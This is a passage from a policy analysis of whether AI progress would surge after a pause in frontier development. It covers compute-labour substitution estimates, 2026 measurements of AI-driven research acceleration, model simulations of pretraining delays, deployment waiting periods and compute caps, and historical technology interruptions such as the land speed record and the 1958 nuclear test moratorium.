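Economists measure this kind of limit with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a company increases its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can largely make up for scarce compute, for example because better researchers choose their experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, each input is of little use without the other.

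Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared changes in each company's research compute per employee with changes in wages and the price of compute. The two versions of their model gave opposite results.

In the baseline version, compute means the total number of operations available for research, and σ is about 2.6. In the other version, compute means the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

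The results differ because the price of a computing operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more of them that labour's share of spending fell, which suggests that compute was replacing labour. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment nearly as large rose faster than wages. Labour's share still fell, so companies apparently kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with staff.

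The data can't show which version is right, as they contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Their estimates don't depend on the exact fraction, but they would change if the fraction varied over time. In the frontier version, the assumption amounts to treating the number of experiments as constant, and they acknowledge that the resulting estimate could be badly wrong.

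If σ is above 1, progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, as before. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

When σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research input feeds back. Whitfill and colleagues cite estimates for OpenAI that put this share at about 0.67 and the return to compute and labour together at about 0.95. Their product is about 0.64, so in this case progress would slow without new chips.

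A compute bottleneck is a weaker reason to expect slow progress after a pause than when AI improves itself on a fixed number of chips, because developers can gain chips during the pause. In the frontier version of the model, the number of experiments depends on research compute divided by the compute used in the largest training runs. If a developer returns with 2.5 times as many chips and keeps its training runs the same size, it can do 2.5 times as many experiments. Research could then restart fast, even if progress doesn't compound afterwards. If the training runs also grow 2.5-fold, the developer can do only as many experiments as before, and research restarts at its old speed.

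Developers might also find ways around the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might get better at this. It is still unclear whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

### Waiting times and work that people still do

Even with unlimited chips, training runs would cause delays, because a frontier run can take three months or more. In the example with *r* at 1.4, software becomes 16 times as efficient in 5.4 months, which is too short for two such runs in a row. Most of that gain would have to come from more efficient ways of running models or from post-training, which can improve an existing model repeatedly. More efficient training would also shorten the runs, but it is unclear by how much.

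Data could limit progress as well. AI agents can get quick feedback on AI research by changing some code and measuring the result. In biology and many other fields, they have to wait for slower and more expensive tests. A restart might therefore speed up AI research and coding much more than other abilities.

Any research task that people still have to do would also reduce the jump. Tadepalli models research tasks as complements, so faster work on some of them can't fully make up for slow work on others. As an extreme case, suppose people do tasks that take up a tenth of the time in each research project, and nobody can speed these up. If AI systems finish the rest 2.5 times as fast, the whole project becomes 2.2 times as fast. If the human tasks take up 30 percent of the time, the project becomes only 1.7 times as fast. However many chips or AI researchers a developer adds, research can't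 become more than ten times as fast in the first case or 3.3 times in the second.

These limits matter more later in an acceleration than on the first day. A developer that still needed people for a tenth of the work could get most of the initial 2.5-fold speedup, but not the 9.4-fold one in the table's most extreme case. Automating more of the work during the restart would raise the maximum speedup.

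### Safety research as a second stockpile

One argument for a late pause is that automated researchers could use the pause to make AI safer. Under one of the rules Gan studies, capability research stops and its compute goes to safety research. A developer that normally gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety research would then give 55 percent to safety research.

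Some of that work could also make AI more capable. A reliable way to supervise models on tasks that people can't check would help developers catch deception, but they could also use it to train models on those tasks. Research on why a model misbehaves may also reveal why it makes ordinary mistakes. Chan and colleagues mention that AI systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A good solution to that problem would be useful for capability research too.

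Developers would also get better at dividing research projects among agents, checking the agents' results and recovering from failed experiments. After the pause, they could assign the same agents to capability research.

Gan's model assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability, so it leaves out this effect, but it can show how much a small overlap might matter. In Gan's fast-growth scenario, compute doubles every six months. If a twelve-month pause began at month 15 of an 18-month takeoff period, the compute freed from capability research could do about 41 units of research during the pause, where one unit is a month's work at the capacity available when takeoff began. Developers would need only about 8 more units to reach top-expert-dominating AI.

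Suppose a tenth of the research done with the freed compute is as useful for capability as ordinary capability research, and developers can't apply it until the pause ends. Applying it would then immediately take them almost a third of the remaining way up Gan's capability scale. The rest would take 0.9 months instead of 1.6. The 10 percent is only an illustration, but even a modest overlap with capability research could matter when a late pause is long compared with the time the remaining progress would take.

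The size of this stockpile would depend on the kind of safety research developers do. Testing models for dangerous abilities probably gives them fewer capability ideas than improving training methods does. But a regulator would have to distinguish the two inside companies whose agents produce more code than people can read. Gan notes that enforcing this rule requires a regulator to observe that the compute reserved for safety is used for safety research. Using all compute to serve customers during a pause would avoid this problem but give up the safety research.

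### How much research AI did in late 2026

By autumn 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing a substantial part of its research, but their abilities were very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated that agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they received in October, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 percent of those with complex code for running models.

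The failures matter for the feedback described above because better code for running models is one of the quickest ways to run more AI researchers on the same chips. In October, agents usually couldn't write that code alone. But people could still write it with the agents' help, and the overall success rate had doubled in seven months.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

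Neither company's figures show how much faster AI research became as a result. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They tracked Anthropic's models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

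Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The tasks were mostly well specified, so progress on messier work could have been slower.

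METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check these judgements, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

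Tadepalli argues that the 80 percent figure is too high because it overlooks compute for experiments. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy more of this compute. Once Tadepalli counts growth in experimental compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, a restart would depend more on stored chips and less on feedback from better software.

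Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the same assessment as evidence that AI makes researchers about ten times as productive. For overall progress to double, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, that requires four to nine times as much labour, and this rises to around ten times because ideas get harder to find. The result is consistent with the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally estimated, although people often misjudge their own productivity. If a tenfold gain in labour only doubles overall progress, other inputs still strongly limit research.

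METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it might be about to meet its separate threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already had. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

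Chan and colleagues judge that automation does not yet bring large enough gains for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, but that newer systems are probably getting close. A twelve-month pause that began in December 2026 would therefore start with people still directing much of the research. In the model Tadepalli uses, if chip growth continued at today's rate, software progress would restart 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast. The speedup would be nearer the top of that range if developers spent the pause learning to automate the tasks their agents still fail.

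## Pausing one input while the others continue: simulations of 2026 proposals

Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the main training run, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no specific incident prompted the decision. The delay didn't apply to the rest of Anthropic's research and development, according to *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026). Researchers could still run experiments, improve existing models through post-training and use those models to do research.

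*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because a company that finishes one model six weeks late can lose its lead over a rival while barely changing when its later models become dangerous.

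### Why only days remain

When Anthropic starts pretraining in January instead of November, it will have the chips that arrived and the methods its researchers found in between, so the model should be better. The main loss is indirect, because for about six weeks in 2027 the researchers will work with an older model instead of the new one, which will slow their research a little.

Research that ran 5 to 7 percent slower for six weeks would lose two to three days. Under Gan's formula, a six-week stop to all capability research at the start of an 18-month takeoff period would leave a residual delay of about two weeks.

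Even a much longer pause on pretraining might not delay AI for long. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough that post-training alone could turn one of them into an AI that fully automates AI research.

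Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. One likely reason is that the simulation behind it multiplies all the compute a developer has ever spent on training by the current quality of its software, so in the simulation a better training method immediately improves the developer's existing model. A real developer has to do a new training run, which is what Anthropic postponed, to get most of the benefit.

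The figure also covers only the pretraining delay. The staff Anthropic moved to safety work came from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Their absence may slow capability research a little further.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The simulation is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones. In the model, AI reaches each milestone when a developer's effective compute passes a threshold.

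Software improves through research effort, which combines compute for experiments, coding labour from people and AI systems, and research taste, the ability to choose experiments well. As effective compute grows, AI systems contribute more coding labour and better taste. This speeds up research, but new ideas also get harder to find.

The model's estimates of how much each input matters come from interviews and surveys. At present, ten times as much experimental compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as many human coders would only double it. Doubling the compute would therefore make research about 1.3 times as fast, and doubling the coders about 1.1 times.

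These numbers help explain why the 2026 proposals differ so much in their effects. Delaying one pretraining run doesn't reduce the compute available for experiments, while capping research compute reduces it directly. A rule against using new models for research leaves the chips in place but limits the labour and taste of the AI systems running on them.

Some of the model's inputs come from fitting trends to data. The original version used METR's time horizons. But someone still has to judge how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him. This change and an estimate that the trend was faster moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

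By August the team had come to doubt that any finite time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to start from how much AI already speeds up software engineers. They estimate how quickly the speedup is growing and extend that trend until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. This evidence is more direct than time horizons, but the level they chose is still a judgement.

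Estimates for the later milestones rest on even less data. The estimated date of superintelligence is very sensitive to how quickly AI systems gain research taste as effective compute grows, which nobody has yet observed at superhuman levels. The builders are also very unsure how fast research would go with unlimited coding labour, and their 90 percent interval runs from 2 to about 200 times today's speed.

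### Waiting before a new model does research

In the essay where he proposed the training delay, Amodei also proposed limiting how fast AI can build its own successors. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

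Gould and Bostock (2026) separately tested this proposal with the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The table combines their results with Lifland's.

| Restriction | Milestone | Delay | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
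| 14-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

A wait can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies to one model after another. Suppose research with a 60-day-old model is always 20 percent slower than with the newest one. A year's worth of progress then takes 15 months, a delay of three months, even though no model waits longer than two months.

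The wait also limits how often an AI system can help build a better one. If each model has to wait 60 days before it helps build the next, at most six rounds are possible in a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. The time needed for training and testing would reduce both numbers.

Gould and Bostock measure the delay to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland's last milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, comes earlier. The rule has more time to slow research before superintelligence arrives, so it makes sense that a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days instead of about 28. The two sets of results agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

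In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. A longer wait gains more time in total but less for each day of waiting, with 2.6 days gained per day in their 14-day wait and 2.1 in their 60-day wait.

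Lifland's estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait may be too high for the rule Amodei described. Lifland assumes the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, but Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. If companies could use smaller improvements immediately, their AI researchers would not be as far behind.

In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a regulator could stop many small steps from adding up to a large one by comparing each new version with the last model to complete its wait. Once any version is substantially more capable than that model, the rule covers the whole family. The wait starts when the developer sends an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, and could last 10 days at first and up to 90 later.

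This proposal lets developers keep training a model while it waits. A stricter rule could also block further training, but annawang decided against that, partly because it would leave developers with a stock of unused algorithms.

### Capping compute for capability research

A cap on research compute would have a larger effect than these waits. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In their illustrative example of an unrestricted company, capability research takes 64 percent of compute and serving customers takes 19 percent. Under a cap, much of the research compute would go to serving customers, and some to safety research and monitoring.

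A simple calculation shows why the answer is near a year. Going from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, its research compute returns to the old level after almost 13 months. From then on, it stays 13 months behind where it would have been without the cap. If total compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as the world's stock does, the gap would be 19 months.

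This calculation overstates the delay to nearby milestones because the company keeps the models and methods it had when the cap began. In Gan's equation, a cut from 64 to 15 percent at the start of an 18-month takeoff period delays top-expert-dominating AI by about nine months. The delay is longer for more distant milestones but levels off at about 13 months.

A constant cap is thus a large one-time setback, after which research compute grows as fast as before. Unlike the lasting slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues studied, it doesn't cause a delay that keeps getting longer. For a cap to do that, a regulator would have to keep lowering the permitted share.

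Larsen and Dean count compute as capability research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also makes AI safer. Compute used for customers' conversations also counts if the company later trains on them. A narrower definition would let companies do some capability research outside the cap.

The AI Futures Project assumed some of this leakage when it modelled a similar rule in August. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they had to publish. That would leave 5 percent for capability research, but the group assumed the safety research would contribute as much to capabilities as another 5 percent of compute. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, this leakage makes capability research about 1.4 times as fast as it would be on the 5 percent alone.

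### Whether the time comes early or late

Two rules that delay the final milestone equally can add that delay at very different capability levels. The AI Futures Project compared constant compute shares with a rule that lets companies use an AI system for research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. It found that constant compute shares add most of their delay at relatively low capability levels. Compared with constant shares, the age rule makes progress faster at lower capability levels and slower at higher ones.

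Gan's equation gives a similar pattern. The next table shows how long developers would take to get through the lower and upper halves of Gan's capability scale if each rule began at month 0 of the takeoff period. The figures are based on the assumptions that a waiting period holds back only the productivity gains from newer models and that developers may keep using the models they have at the start.

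| Rule | Lower half | Upper half | Whole takeoff period |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 15.1 months | 2.9 months | 18.0 months |
| Research compute cut from 64 to 15 percent | 23.4 months | 3.7 months | 27.1 months |
| 60-day wait for each new model | 16.5 months | 4.1 months | 20.6 months |
| Nine-month wait for each new model | 19.2 months | 6.1 months | 25.3 months |

The cap adds more than eight months to the lower half and about three weeks to the upper half. It slows research by the same factor throughout, so most of the delay falls in the lower half, where developers would have spent most of the period without the cap. They also have more chips when they reach the upper half than they would have had at that point without the cap.

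The 60-day wait adds only two and a half months, but almost half of that delay falls in the upper half, which takes 40 percent longer. A two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest one early in the takeoff period, but far behind it near the end because progress is much faster by then. The nine-month wait more than doubles the length of the upper half.

A strict age rule would initially slow research more than the nine-month wait in the table, because as soon as the rule took effect, developers would have to stop using any model less than nine months old, including ones they already relied on.

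Limits on research models also have a larger effect when takeoff is fast. If AI improves slowly, researchers lose little by using a nine-month-old model. The AI Futures Project thinks the rule might be acceptable to people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself, since they would expect it to burden companies very little.

The group would prefer to gain time late in the takeoff period, when it expects AI to be both more dangerous and more useful for safety research. It therefore values a year gained from a compute cap less than a year spread over higher capability levels. Gaining time early does have one advantage if a company's security is poor, because keeping its models weaker for longer gives thieves less to steal.

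Similar reasoning counts against an early pause. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argues that a pause ending before the critical period may not lengthen that period and may even shorten it. Since nobody knows when the critical period will begin, felipecalerof favours limits that regulators can adjust, such as a cap that rises over time.

Because a cap works immediately and a wait works better later, a government could use both. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) recommends this combination if it is politically feasible. The paper rates caps alone as about equal to waits alone or slightly better, but the difference is so small that it would support whichever was much more feasible.

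### How uncertain the estimates are

Lifland describes the estimated delays from a 60- to 90-day wait as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. Estimates of two days and a year are so far apart that, even with large errors, it is fairly safe to conclude that a 15 percent cap does far more than a six-week pretraining delay. A difference between estimates of two and three months is much less reliable.

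Every estimate depends on the assumed speed of takeoff. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for full automation of AI research to 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. If takeoff is earlier and faster, a rule that starts in January 2027 has less time to work before each milestone, but each day of waiting holds back research more.

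The relative effect of caps and waits depends on whether compute or labour drives progress. If better algorithms came only from experimental compute, as in the main model of Whitfill and colleagues, a wait that kept new models out of research would cause no delay, but a cap still would. If AI labour could easily replace experiments, a wait would cause more delay and a cap less.

Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to growth in research compute and concludes that this favours rules limiting such compute. The AI Futures Model also gives compute a large role, so its results for waits already allow for the possibility that better AI researchers are short of chips much of the time.

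### What is ready to use when a rule ends

Each rule leaves a different input that developers could use to catch up quickly. According to Larsen and colleagues, limits on pretraining leave unused algorithms, and compute caps leave chips that developers could move back to capability research. A waiting period leaves finished models that are more capable than the ones doing research.

If a regulator suddenly lifted either the compute cap or the nine-month wait in the last table when AI reached the middle of Gan's capability scale, research would become about 2.1 times as fast. Lifting the 60-day wait at that point would make it about 1.3 times as fast.

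The speedup would probably come sooner after a wait than after a cap, because a developer could start using its newest model the day a wait ended but would need time to take chips back from customers after a cap ended.

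## Technology performance after interruptions: the search for catch-up

In the simulations above, research speeds up after a rule ends because developers can use the inputs it had held back. If unused inputs usually cause such a surge, some other technologies should have surged after a war or a law interrupted them. In 2023, AI Impacts published Heninger's doubts about catch-up, which rest partly on a search that found no good examples of such surges.

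### What the search covered

Heninger went through several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and production over time. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* has 21 case studies, mostly of records such as the longest bridge span.

Heninger looked for graphs of technology performance that showed steady growth, then a flat stretch, then growth fast enough to return to the old trend. A graph counted as catch-up only if something outside the technology had caused the interruption and better inputs had driven the recovery.

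The outside cause matters because technologies often stall when engineers reach the limits of a design, and growth then returns when somebody finds a better one, whether or not unused inputs have piled up. A war or a ban stops work that could otherwise have continued, as a pause in AI development would. Heninger therefore also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

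### The land speed record

Heninger found only one case of faster growth after an outside interruption, the land speed record. The record rose from 134 mph in 1922 to 368 mph in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. John Cobb raised it to 394 mph in 1947, and nobody beat that for almost 16 years.

Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Craig Breedlove drove a jet car at 407 mph in 1963 and reached 601 mph in 1965. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, the rate of progress rose from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet record, in October 1964, to 164 mph a year from then through 1965.

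The table compares the main records with a straight line fitted to those from 1922 to 1939. The line rises by about 14 mph a year.

| Record | When the old trend would have reached it | When a driver reached it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 mph | early 1942 | September 1947 | 5½ years |
| 407 mph | early 1943 | summer 1963 | 20 years |
| 601 mph | early 1957 | November 1965 | 9 years |
| 622 mph | mid-1958 | October 1970 | 12 years |
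| 763 mph | late 1968 | October 1997 | 29 years |

Just over two years of jet racing cut the delay from 20 years to nine. This was catch-up, but it stopped before the record returned to its old trend, and the delay then grew again.

The war explains only part of the stall, since Cobb was racing again by 1947 and the longest gap came afterwards. Heninger's explanation is that private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. But the record cars used military engines. Smithsonian magazine's *The Bonneville Jet Wars* reports that Breedlove bought a fighter engine for $500 and his rival Art Arfons paid $600 for a more modern one.

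The rules were also an obstacle. AI Impacts notes that motor racing's governing body did not at first recognise Breedlove's 1963 record, partly because his engine did not drive the wheels. Officials agreed to accept such cars only in December 1964, and by then jet cars had reached 537 mph. So part of the surge came from people who used jet engines before the rules allowed them.

Builders needed time to learn to use the new engines. Three jet cars appeared in 1962, but none set a record that year, and the first jet record beat Cobb's by only 13 mph. Once three rival builders were competing, they added nearly 200 mph to the record in about five weeks of racing, spread over two autumns.

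Heninger cautions that few people put much money into this record. If it had mattered more, someone might have built a jet car sooner and progress would have been smoother. That reasoning doesn't apply to a legal ban on AI training. Developers would have plenty of money and strong rivals, but the law would stop them all from training until the same day.

The same record had stalled earlier, barely rising between 1906 and 1922. Afterwards it grew at about its old pace, roughly 14 mph a year compared with 12 before, even though aircraft engines had improved greatly during the First World War and many record cars of the 1920s used them. Builders could take a better engine from another industry after both stalls, but only the second ended in a surge.

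### Stalls with technical causes

The graph closest to the shape Heninger was looking for shows the capacity of optical fibre, measured as bandwidth times distance. Capacity rose steadily, flattened, then rose sharply and rejoined the old trend. But the stall had a technical cause. Fibre systems improved in generations, and most new generations needed one major design change, but the fourth needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger gain.

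The collision energy of particle accelerators also rose in bursts that began around 1930, 1945 and 1970. Each design gave diminishing returns until physicists came up with a new one. Heninger excludes both technologies because no outside event interrupted them.

One reader objected that the cause of a stall should make little difference to what happens next, because useful inputs accumulate during any stall, whether the obstacle is technical or legal, and people use them once the obstacle is gone. Heninger replied that a series of design improvements can look like a pause followed by catch-up but works differently.

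Heninger is right to leave these cases out when asking how often bans lead to surges, but the reader has a point about how quickly a technology recovers. Fibre regained its trend quickly because several improvements came into use together. AI developers could be in a similar position after a pause that let them collect new methods without using them.

### Alcohol and nuclear power

The United States banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. American industry became more efficient in those years and foreign producers kept working, so drinks might have been much cheaper to make when the ban ended. Heninger could not find the prices to check this, because officials recorded the cost of particular goods before Prohibition and mostly total spending or production after it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, but this is weak evidence against a sharp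 fall in cost, because the ban ended during the Great Depression, when people had less to spend.

Nuclear power is Heninger's example of a field where nobody expects an overhang. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules made them far more expensive. Nuclear advocates think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If costs returned to the old trend instead, they would fall by a factor of a million, which no advocate predicts.

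The million comes from fitting a trend to only four years, 1963 to 1966, and extending it over more than half a century. Heninger acknowledges that costs probably wouldn't have followed the trend for that long. The example also describes what advocates expect, so it can't show what would happen if governments relaxed the rules.

Another reader argued that nuclear power has an overhang, because engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. Since the workforce and factories never grew to match these designs, the reader expected progress to be slow while the industry rebuilt, then faster. Heninger answered that such examples resemble overhang but differ from it in important ways, and that hundreds of other graphs look nothing like it.

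### Few interruptions to learn from

The several hundred graphs may contain very few suitable interruptions. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) analysed 62 technologies from the Performance Curve Database and found that annual production rarely fell by much. It included only technologies with at least ten years of data without a gap, which would exclude a product that a ban had taken off the market. Heninger searched a larger version of the database and didn't impose that rule, but production probably grew steadily in most of the other entries too.

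Without interruptions, the data can't settle whether technologies catch up. Nagy and colleagues compared several formulas for falling costs, including these two:

Moore's law: cost ∝ exp(−mt)

Wright's law: cost ∝ (total production to date)^(−w)

Here t is time, and m and w set how fast costs fall. Moore's law is a calendar-time model and Wright's law is a cumulative-input model. Suppose a product gets 10 percent cheaper each year until a ban stops production for five years. When production resumes, the product is 41 percent cheaper under Moore's law, as if the ban had never happened, but costs the same as before the ban under Wright's law.

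Wright's law forecast the costs of the 62 technologies only slightly better than Moore's law, because total production nearly always grew roughly exponentially. If it grows as exp(gt), Wright's law gives cost ∝ exp(−wgt), which is Moore's law with m = wg. Only a large break in production would clearly separate the two laws, and the data contain hardly any such breaks.

The selection of the 21 case studies was biased in a way that should have made catch-up easier to find. AI Impacts mostly chose technologies that looked likely to have jumped, and 20 of the 38 trends it examined did jump substantially. If interruptions often led to jumps, these cases should have included several examples. According to Heninger, jumps more often followed accelerating growth than a stall. However, a series of records is flat whenever nobody beats the last one, so a real interruption is hard to recognise.

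At least one of the jumps followed an interruption. During the First World War, the Daily Mail suspended its prize for a non-stop flight across the Atlantic (Grace 2020). In 1919 Alcock and Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. Grace attributes the jump mainly to range. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not count towards the transatlantic record until one could fly that far. The war may have made the jump larger by delaying attempts while bombers improved.

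Heninger doesn't say how many of the graphs included an outside interruption, so readers can't calculate how often catch-up followed one. If catch-up followed 30 percent of interruptions, a search that covered five would find no examples 17 percent of the time, but a search that covered 20 would almost always find at least one. The lack of clear examples is therefore only weak evidence that catch-up is rare, even outside AI.

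### How AI differs from these technologies

A reader's comment on the AI Impacts post makes the strongest objection to applying the result to AI. Most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, so better inputs don't help much while that research is stopped. A bridge builder with cheaper steel, for example, still has to design a longer span. AI may instead be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper with or without a pause and lets developers train larger versions of existing models. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models suggests that this works even when methods stay the same.

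Heninger's point about falling demand for chips is a partial answer, because lower demand during a pause would slow improvement in chips, AI's main input. Jet engines, in contrast, would have improved even without racing cars, which account for almost none of the demand for them.

AI's history includes something close to an overhang. Researchers trained AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for labelling images, on graphics chips that manufacturers had developed mainly for computer games. But Grace found that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend in its main contest, though that trend was very short. No ban had stopped researchers from trying the chips as soon as they seemed useful.

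No technology in either collection could do research on its own successors. Heninger's cases are therefore more relevant to an early pause than to a late one.

### Restrictions that never fully end

Developers can catch up only if a pause ends, and Heninger thinks most restrictions don't. Legislators are expected to respond to problems with new rules but gain little from removing old ones, a pattern known as the regulatory ratchet. Laws with an expiry date are uncommon, and some remain in force after that date. The tax cuts passed under George W. Bush were due to expire after ten years, but Congress made them permanent in 2013 for individuals earning less than $400,000. Even a party that wins elections by promising to repeal a law may fail to do so, as the Republicans did with Barack Obama's health care law.

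Heninger also cites a 2023 preprint by Zach Freitas-Groff on policies that American states decided by narrow margins in referendums. About 40 percent were still in force after a few decades, and the share was about the same after a century. Because the votes were close, overwhelming initial support can't explain why these policies lasted.

These findings suggest that an AI ban with no end date could easily last many years. They are less informative about a twelve-month pause that ends unless somebody renews it. The tax cuts are a poor comparison too, because letting them expire would have raised many voters' taxes, while renewing a pause would impose costs on a rich industry. Heninger expects a ban to weaken its opponents, but AI companies that could keep selling their existing models would still have money for lobbying.

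A restriction can also end only partly, as when detailed safety rules replaced the 1970s moratorium on recombinant DNA. If a regulator replaced a pause on frontier training with a lasting cap on research compute, developers could use only some of their accumulated chips for research, and the catch-up jump would be smaller.

The persistence of restrictions may also help explain why Heninger found so few examples of catch-up, since we can't observe how fast a technology would have recovered if it is still restricted. If restrictions usually persist, an AI pause is less likely to be followed by catch-up. But that is no reason to expect slow progress after a pause that ends completely.

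## Moratoria during which preparation continued: warships and nuclear tests

After two military restrictions ended, the activity they had stopped fully resumed, so they resemble a temporary AI pause more closely than most of the cases in Heninger's search. The United States and the Soviet Union tested no nuclear weapons from November 1958 until September 1961, and the main naval powers laid down almost no battleships between 1922 and 1936. In both periods, the rivals continued the work that the restrictions still allowed. The Soviet Union then resumed testing at several times its old pace, while battleship building took years to recover.

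### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from 31 October while it negotiated a ban. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) describes what followed from inside the American test programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to negotiate but refused to stop testing. Soviet tests nevertheless ended on 3 November. The halt relied on public statements, without inspections. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev promised in January 1960, after the formal American commitment had lapsed, not to test unless Western countries did.

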